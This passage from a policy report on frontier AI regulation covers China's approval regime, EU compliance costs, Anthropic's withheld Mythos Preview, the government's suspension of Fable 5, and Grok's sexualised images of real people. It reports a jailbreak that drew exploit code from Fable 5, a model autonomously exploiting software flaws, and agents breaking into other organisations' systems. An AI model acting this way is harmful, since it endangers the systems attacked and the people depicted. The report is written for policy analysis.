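The first eight of the 31 risks concern "core socialist values" and include subverting state power and damaging national unity. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers. The list would stop a chatbot that criticised the Communist Party, but it was not designed to test whether a model can break into a hospital's network.

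The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, 346 by March 2025 and more than 600 by that November. Approval can take months. An employee of one company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for reasons that were never made clear, and that the company had to guess what to change. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until August 31, when the first approvals were granted. Companies that build on an approved model can use a simpler local registration, which reduces the burden on small firms.

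China's approval system has clearly changed how chatbots behave, since Chinese ones refuse political questions that others answer. It also weakens the claim that any approval system would halt an AI industry, because hundreds of services have passed and the best Chinese models remain only months behind the best American ones.

China's approval system is much weaker evidence that approval could prevent a catastrophe. A fixed list of questions can test for forbidden opinions quickly and cheaply, while testing for dangerous skills takes experts, time and secure equipment. The rules also exempt research and internal use, so they would not have covered an attack that began in a company's own test environment. The system harms Chinese users who want to discuss politics. Its use for censorship is also a warning to other countries, because an agency that can block a model for being dangerous may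 also be able to block it for the content it produces.

### Launch delays and compliance costs

AI products have often reached Europe late, but the best-known delays came from laws on privacy and competition.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Kind of law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, nearly four months after the US launch | Privacy |
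| Meta's AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after the US launch | Privacy |
| Apple's AI features for iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US launch | Competition |

In 2024 Meta also withheld Llama models that can interpret images from European developers, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after all of these decisions. The delays show that digital regulation in general keeps some products from Europeans, at least for a time, but not that the rules on frontier models add to this effect. Companies also choose which reason to give in public, and they can benefit from blaming a law they want to weaken.

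The AI Act's safety duties should cause less delay than an approval system, because a developer can launch once it has submitted its report. The risk assessment may still delay the launch by weeks. Judging whether that delay is worthwhile requires weighing it against what the assessment finds, and no public data allow that comparison.

The best-known cost estimates also come from interested parties. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The think tank is affiliated with ITIF, which receives money from technology companies. The European Commission, which proposed the act, expected a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 to incur costs of €9,000 to €14,500, roughly 5% to 9% of its value. Both estimates cover software for purposes such as hiring and lending, so neither measures what a frontier developer has to spend.

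For frontier models, there are mostly arguments about particular compliance tasks. Charnock and colleagues, who work at an AI safety research programme and favour more disclosure, propose that developers report test results for their internal models at least every 90 days. They think this would cost fairly little because developers already publish such results at launch, though they acknowledge that the more complex tests need a lot of computing power. They are more concerned that revealing how a company uses its own models could help competitors and attackers, so they suggest publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

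Most of the duties in the American state laws do not apply to small developers. The copyright requests to more than 30 companies suggest that the European act covers more developers. Arab48 notes that publishing a model openly removes some of the paperwork, but the copyright duties still apply, and models with systemic risk get no exemption. Even a training-data summary may be a nuisance for a start-up with three engineers, though it is a much smaller burden than a full risk assessment. It is too early to tell whether these duties have kept any developer out of the European market.

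### No untouched group

Even with complete records, it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one of these laws, because few similar developers are not subject to it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all face California's law, the AI Act, American consumer law and their own voluntary commitments at the same time. If California's law makes OpenAI improve its test environment, people in Texas and Japan benefit too, so they can't serve as a comparison.

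Comparing the same companies before and after a law takes effect does not isolate the law's effect, because too much else has changed. In 2026, models became much better at hacking, the Hugging Face attack alarmed the industry, and developers learned from one another's failures. Total risk could rise even if a law reduced the risk from each model.

A few narrower comparisons might work. Until European enforcement extends to older models in August 2027, researchers could check whether a developer protects those models less well than its new ones, after allowing for the new models' greater abilities. If a developer switches on a safeguard only in Europe, researchers could compare misuse there with misuse elsewhere. They will also be able to see whether reporting changes when the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027 and the deadline falls to 72 hours, though the effects of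 three state laws with similar duties will be hard to tell apart.

All of these comparisons need better data on incidents. OpenAI's figure of 80 losses of control means little unless we know how much testing produced it. Suppose a developer has 80 incidents in one million hours of agents' work and, a year later, 100 incidents in four million hours. The total has risen by a quarter, but the rate has fallen from 80 to 25 per million hours. Regulators would need counts of both incidents and hours worked, with near misses included and incidents defined the same way for every company. Few governments collect anything like this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group led from China and Britain, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

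Researchers would also need the date each company introduced each safeguard, the date and stated reason for each delayed launch, and the staff time spent on compliance. The companies already have this information, and regulators could collect it confidentially and publish totals.

The AI Office could create a comparison group by choosing at random which claims in safety reports to check first, as California's workplace inspectors chose employers. It will not have enough testers to check every claim at once, so some areas will have to wait. It could later see whether developers had fixed more weaknesses in the areas it checked first than in those still waiting. The result would be imprecise because there are so few companies, and developers might improve everything because they didn't know which areas would be checked next. But the comparison would measure the effect of inspection, which no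 law in force has yet made possible.

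## Case studies of withheld, suspended and reviewed models

The same laws cover nearly every frontier developer, so for now studying individual decisions can reveal more than comparing companies. In 2026, Anthropic chose to withhold one model, and the US government forced it to withdraw another. The White House set up a voluntary review for developers, and regulators in several countries acted against a chatbot that was already causing harm.

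### Mythos Preview, held back by choice

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the same skill helps defenders and attackers. Anthropic therefore limited the model to cybersecurity work by organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

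Eleven outside companies and foundations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined Project Glasswing at its launch, and more than 40 other organisations also got access to the model. Anthropic's document *Project Glasswing* put the company's contribution at up to $100 million in free use of the model.

No law required this restraint, and according to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's own safety framework did not require it either. The risk assessment under that framework covered chemical and biological weapons, models acting against the company's wishes, and automated research, and Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks to be low. Its managers deserve credit for acting on a danger that their written rules did not require them to act on, but a law that only makes developers follow their own frameworks, as California's does, would not have stopped a less careful company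 from launching.

Outside tests support Anthropic's view that the model was unusually good at hacking. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how it would do against a well-protected target.

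*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about 15 hacking benchmarks and estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that its public launch had not led to a catastrophe. The paper responds that some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, while others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

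That lead is a rough estimate of how much time the restraint could give defenders. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would match Mythos Preview around November 2026, with a full range of July 2026 to May 2027. Defenders got a head start of months, which is valuable only if they used it to repair their software.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the free credits paid for far more searching than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A flaw also remains dangerous until someone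 fixes it and users install the fix.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, called the delay a reasonable trade-off for giving trusted teams more time. But Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that, despite the restriction, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and then used it regularly. Anthropic also chose which organisations got protection first, and those it left out had no way to appeal.

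By late April, the White House had objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company lacked computing power and said the two sides were talking. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations. Officials had thus gained a say in which customers a private company served, though no law set out when they could object.

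### Fable 5, switched off by order

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on June 9. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in the Glasswing programme.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either version. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off access for everyone.

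The government's case rested on a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives David Sacks's account, in which a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated the jailbreak. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused, according to Sacks. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

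Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter contained no details, that officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later studied Amazon's report and repeated the tests on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that many weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

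The comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's best argument, because anyone with Amazon's report can repeat it. If Haiku gives an attacker the same help, removing Fable 5 doesn't protect anyone from that attack. But a filter that fails on a harmless request may also fail on a dangerous one, and this filter restricted one of the best hacking models in the world, so officials had reason to ask how far the weakness extended. Anthropic thinks no developer can block every jailbreak, so the disagreement was over how much failure to accept, which no rule specified.

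Lawyers also doubted that the government had the power it used. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence, and has often done so to keep advanced chips from China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the action against Anthropic the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive a model's answers, not its weights, and that Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. One regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

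The government's best reply would be that foreign laboratories can copy a model by training on its answers, so access to the model gives away some of the technology. The Harvard essay considers this a stretch, because the bureau has said that a technology is not released merely because someone could obtain it. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, and that the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

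Others asked why the order covered only one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect the government was targeting it. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new order. This does not prove a political motive, but the government had published no standard that people could have used to rule one out.

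On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common industry safety standard. Lutnick used the language of a licensing authority in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describing the government's work as helping to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

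The episode supports one of the regulators' points, that a government can get a hosted model off the market in hours. It also led to a better filter, but the product was unavailable for 18 days. If Larkfield earned all of its $600 million a year from one model, an 18-day suspension would cost it about $30 million, 30 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. Glasswing partners lost their newest tool for two weeks, although Anthropic's older models stayed available.

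The evidence on self-governance is mixed too. One company found a weakness in another's model, as supporters of private testing would hope. But if Sacks's account is right, the developer then put sales ahead of fixing it, and nobody outside the government could have made it act.

### What criteria, a hearing or a court would have changed

Published criteria would probably have changed the most. After the dispute, Anthropic proposed judging a jailbreak by four things: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because anyone can ask a model to repair code. The result would depend on how the four scores are combined, which the proposal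 leaves open.

Even so, officials could have tested the first point within days by running Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5. They would also have had to explain why they left GPT-5.5 on sale. Comparing a model with existing tools also has a weakness, because the tools keep improving. If regulators let each new model be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model they started with, even though each increase looked small.

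A hearing could have established whether Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. It might not have brought the model back sooner, since even the FRONTIER Act would allow 30 days for a decision after a developer requests a hearing, and negotiation took 18 days. Notice before the order would have mattered more, because Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train its new filter and could have done so with the model still on sale, provided the danger was as small as the company believed.

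A court would have been most useful on the legal question. If Commerce had needed a judge's approval first, it would have had to explain on June 12 why answering a foreigner's question is an export. A customer sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the controls a week later. Judges are less well placed to decide whether a jailbreak is dangerous. A court that rejected the export theory would also have left the government with no quick way to act against a dangerous model.

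Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

The United States had no release law in June, but the government imposed the suspension using a law written for other purposes. Sacks defended this, although he opposes new rules for developers. The suspension also weakens the common assumption that the market will decide if there is no release law. For developers, the realistic alternative to a release law may be an improvised order, with less warning and fewer rights than a statute would give them.

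### A review that companies may decline

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order on reviewing new models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that he had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

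The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the review. It was to work as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model".
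3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order's 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be months before public release, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. For Mythos Preview, the review could have started around March 8, less than two weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model widely. That would have let officials give their views before Anthropic chose its first partners.

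The order defines covered models only by their hacking ability. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered, though the government also tests some models under separate agreements with developers. The order does not use training compute or revenue as criteria, so a small company's model could be covered. It also sets no conditions on internal use.

The order does not mention open weights. A developer that planned to publish a model's weights could offer the model for review, and the NSA could find that it was covered. But the order rules out using this review to create a compulsory permit for the "publication, release, or distribution" of a model, so officials could not use it to stop the developer from publishing. Early access would still give trusted partners time to repair their software before everyone gets the model on publication day.

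The unpublished framework may contain more detail. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed the government had finished it by the August 1 deadline but gave no details. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but not public. The White House also would not say when companies would start using it.

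It is unclear how much even the companies knew about it. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor cited people who said that those companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on August 4. Both could be true if the draft was only an outline. Semafor also noted that a company without an invitation would have trouble deciding whether to join.

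Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, which could teach attackers and let developers train their models to pass. The White House could still publish the procedure, including who makes each decision, how a developer can challenge one and what happens after a bad result, without revealing anything about hacking.

The review is formally voluntary, since the order contains no penalty for staying out, but Kessler's testimony makes it look less so. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that had seen Fable 5 become unavailable in one evening would take that seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider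 building the 30 days into their launch plans and warned that the framework could become a foundation for heavier oversight. This fits Dean Ball's complaint that the federal programme has become a licensing system with unknown requirements.

Taking part in testing before launch may not protect a developer from restrictions either. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The US government still restricted the model three days after its release. A review with no agreed pass mark gives officials useful information, but a developer cannot rely on the result.

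The review also starts too late to address the main danger of the summer, when AI agents that were still being tested or used internally broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents prompted official inquiries in California and Europe and shifted the debate from what developers may release to what they may run in their own laboratories.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The dispute over Grok began after harm had occurred, whereas those over Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were about harm that might happen. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women and girls to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

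The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children. The group has a history of conflict with X, which once sued it unsuccessfully, and its count includes images that are legal in some places.

| Date | xAI and X | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| January 2, 2026 | | India gives X 72 hours to act |
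| January 8 | | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok |
| January 9 | X limits Grok's image-making on the network to paying subscribers | |
| January 10–11 | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| January 12 | | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| January 14 | X says Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothes there | California opens an investigation |
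| January 26 | | The European Commission opens a formal case against X |
| December 2 | | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools starts to apply |

X's first restriction left the feature available to paying subscribers, and non-subscribers could still use Grok's separate app. X announced a stronger restriction after two countries had blocked the chatbot and Britain had opened an investigation. This timing suggests that official pressure worked, although bad publicity was also growing. When Reuters journalists tested Grok again in late January, after the announcement, it still produced sexualised images in response to 29 of 43 requests.

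Customers and investors applied little visible pressure. On January 6, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, though investors had probably agreed to most of that earlier. Apple and Google kept X and Grok in their app stores after three US senators asked them to remove both. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks. Most of the people in the photographs were not xAI's customers, so they could not punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Some of them sued, but a lawsuit cannot remove every copy of an image once thousands of people have copied it.

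This harm would have been easy to find before release. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge reported that Grok's video tool had made nude clips of a famous singer without being asked for nudity. A tester needed only a photograph and one sentence, not a classified benchmark or a laboratory. A rule requiring companies to test for this harm and fix what they found could have prevented much of the damage at little cost.

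Officials relied mainly on laws about online platforms, privacy and consumer protection, because the laws on frontier models were of almost no use. The American frontier-model laws concern mass deaths and billion-dollar losses, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the EU's broader rules on systemic risk. A new federal duty for American platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint did not apply until May.

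The EU then added a specific ban to the AI Act, and this ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A ban on one function is much easier to apply than a general judgement that a model is safe, because an inspector can check whether a product removes people's clothes. It also has little effect on legitimate users. But it took effect about eleven months after the worst of the abuse, and regulators cannot enforce it against people who run open image models on their own computers.

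The Grok case, compared with the suspension of Fable 5, supports critics who fear arbitrary enforcement. The US government cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 within hours over a weakness with no known victims, but left Grok on the market even though it had harmed a great many people. The two cases fell under different laws, and national security officials do not handle abusive images. Still, a company could reasonably conclude that the government's reaction depends more on which office learns of a problem than on how much harm the model does.

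### What prominent cases leave out

All of these cases became known because somebody had a reason to publicise them. Anthropic announced both its restraint and its later grievance, and much of the evidence on both comes from the company. A developer leaves no public record if it quietly drops a dangerous feature after an internal test, or if it ignores a bad result and no harm follows.

This selection can especially distort the picture of government review. Suppose officials examine 40 models, catch a real danger in two of them and wrongly delay three. The companies whose models were wrongly delayed will complain, the companies with the dangerous models will say nothing, and the government will keep its findings classified. The public will then hear of three mistakes and no successes, even if the two successes prevented far more harm than the delays caused.

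No one knows what would have happened if these models had been handled differently. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers might have caused a disaster, or software companies might have found their flaws even faster. The public release of GPT-5.5 is only a partial comparison, because Epoch AI rated that model several months behind Mythos Preview at writing attacks. Attackers had three days to use the Fable 5 jailbreak before the shutdown, which is too short a time to show whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

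Grok offers a slightly better chance of a comparison because Indonesia and Malaysia, and soon after the Philippines, blocked it for a time, while most countries did not. Researchers with X's records could check whether abusive images of Indonesians and Malaysians fell faster in number than those of people in countries without a block. However, users can get around a national block, and X tightened its own rules four days after the first block began, which leaves a very short period to compare.

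## What the public, experts and AI employees say

Verasight polled 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was off the market. Asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

The public's answers help show whether people would consent to a rule, which affects how easily legislators can pass it and how long it lasts. Respondents had no way of knowing whether an agency would catch a dangerous model, so their answers aren't evidence about that. Experts and AI employees know more about the models, but they too are mostly predicting how a rule would work.

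### How worried people are

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) thought it was too quick. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported almost the same overall figure, 63%, though 16% of respondents said they were not sure.

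Roser (2026) compared five surveys with different questions in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. He left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the gap depended heavily on the answers offered. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society, and nearly all chose one or the other. The gap was much smaller, with 57% answering bad and 42% good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad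 for society, oppose more data centers*.

Wording matters even more when polls ask about human extinction. The table compares the Ipsos poll with three others, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| Pollster and date in 2026 | Sample | View | Share |
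|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First for Politico, September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, October | 2,545 adults | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

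Somebody who puts the risk at 1% could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned and tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely. The 73% figure therefore measures worry, not an expectation of disaster. Even people who expect a disaster may not base their vote on it. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their top two issues, though that poll was taken before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

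Opinion of AI is different in other countries, so American polls are a poor guide to what voters there would accept. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

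### Government, companies or both

Poll results on who should control AI depend on whether people have to pick one body. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry was the most common single choice, but 61% chose some part of government.

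In a May 2026 Fox News poll on AI, 54% of 1,002 registered voters said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, while 51% said this of the federal government and 39% of the states, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026). Similarly, in a September CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together and tended to doubt that companies would do it responsibly alone, according to *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026). This view is closer to co-regulation than to government regulation or self-governance alone.

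Support for checks before release is broad. In Verasight's poll, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. A further question found that 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". But the question applied only when a risk had already been established, and Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about whether one had been. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

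An older poll, conducted in January 2025 by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,228 people to choose between approaches to regulation, including one close to licensing. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% wanted compulsory safety measures and approval by a government board before deployment, 7% preferred regulating only users, and 20% were unsure. These answers total 100%, so the poll apparently offered no middle option, such as disclosure without approval, and some of the 73% might have preferred a lighter rule.

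The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% of the 1,007 likely voters it polled in June 2026 want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But the pollsters asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and some respondents agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable, which inflates such results.

A better measure of demand for regulation is whether people think the government has done enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults on this question in February and March 2026. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% wanted more regulation. Only 52% thought the federal government should lead rather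 than the states, so the survey offers little support for a permanent ban on state laws.

### When the question mentions a cost

Few people seem to object to safety standards that would delay AI development. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were against. Support is lower for stricter measures. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down.

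None of these questions included a cost for safety rules. The nearest comparison is a Politico poll on data centres, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. In that poll, 37% of respondents said they would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. They were giving up a benefit rather than paying for protection, so support for release rules might hold up better. Still, the result is a reason to distrust figures like 86% as a forecast of what voters would accept if AI products cost more or arrived later.

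Americans seem to want both safety and a lead over China, and most choose safety if they can't have both. CBS found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet also want development to slow down. When Fox made voters choose in December, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. When AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be to the government, about 8 in 10 adults gave the highest rating to keeping AI under human control and slightly under half gave it to competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But a question about China in general is easier to answer than one about a particular rule that would cut American companies' lead from four months to one.

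The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has made the fullest attempt to test opinion against counterarguments. Its report *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. The researchers first briefed people on each proposal, then showed them arguments for and against it that experts on both sides had reviewed.

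Between 59% and 69% of participants found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that caution would hurt innovation and that the private sector can respond to risks faster than the government. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79% wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use, almost the same as the 81% in 2024. RCR Wireless' *University of Maryland survey found that support for AI regulation crosses party* (2025) reports that participants also worried about China pulling ahead, but worried more about harms that nobody would address until after they happened.

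Support for testing therefore does not depend on people hearing only one side. However, the question was about programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care. It is much easier for a government tester to check whether a hiring program is biased than to check whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. The sample also came from opt-in panels, the kind Roser excluded.

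People distrust AI companies as well as the government, so their distrust of the government does not lead them to favour self-governance. In January 2026, 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Quinnipiac found in September that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Verasight asked about the rules that companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% thought the rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

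Confidence in the government may also depend on who runs it. Supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups in the Fox poll in which a majority had confidence. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. This distrust may be why "independent" standards and reviews got 86% and 89% support, while giving the government the final say got 49%. The questions differ too much to be sure, but a law that relied on outside assessors would probably be easier to defend to the public than one that let a minister or president decide.

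### Experts on particular measures

Experts can judge measures that most of the public has never heard of, but researchers can't sample them at random because no complete list of AI experts exists. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues instead surveyed people they had selected from AI laboratories, universities and civil society. They invited 92 and 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before deployment and undergo third-party audits. But the researchers asked what laboratories should do, not what the law should require, so supporters of voluntary audits and supporters of compulsory ones could give the same answer.

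A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) by Risto Uuk and colleagues, asked whether 27 measures would reduce risk. The 76 respondents were specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Three measures stood out: incident reporting combined with sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of respondents rated each of these effective in all four areas of risk the survey covered.

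Expert opinion is closer to evidence on whether rules would work, since people who know how an attack on a power grid happens can say which check might stop it. But these are still predictions, and whether they come true could depend on details. Audits in Gujarat, for example, became far more honest once factories no longer chose and paid the auditors, and an expert who supports "third-party audits" may mean only audits with that kind of independence.

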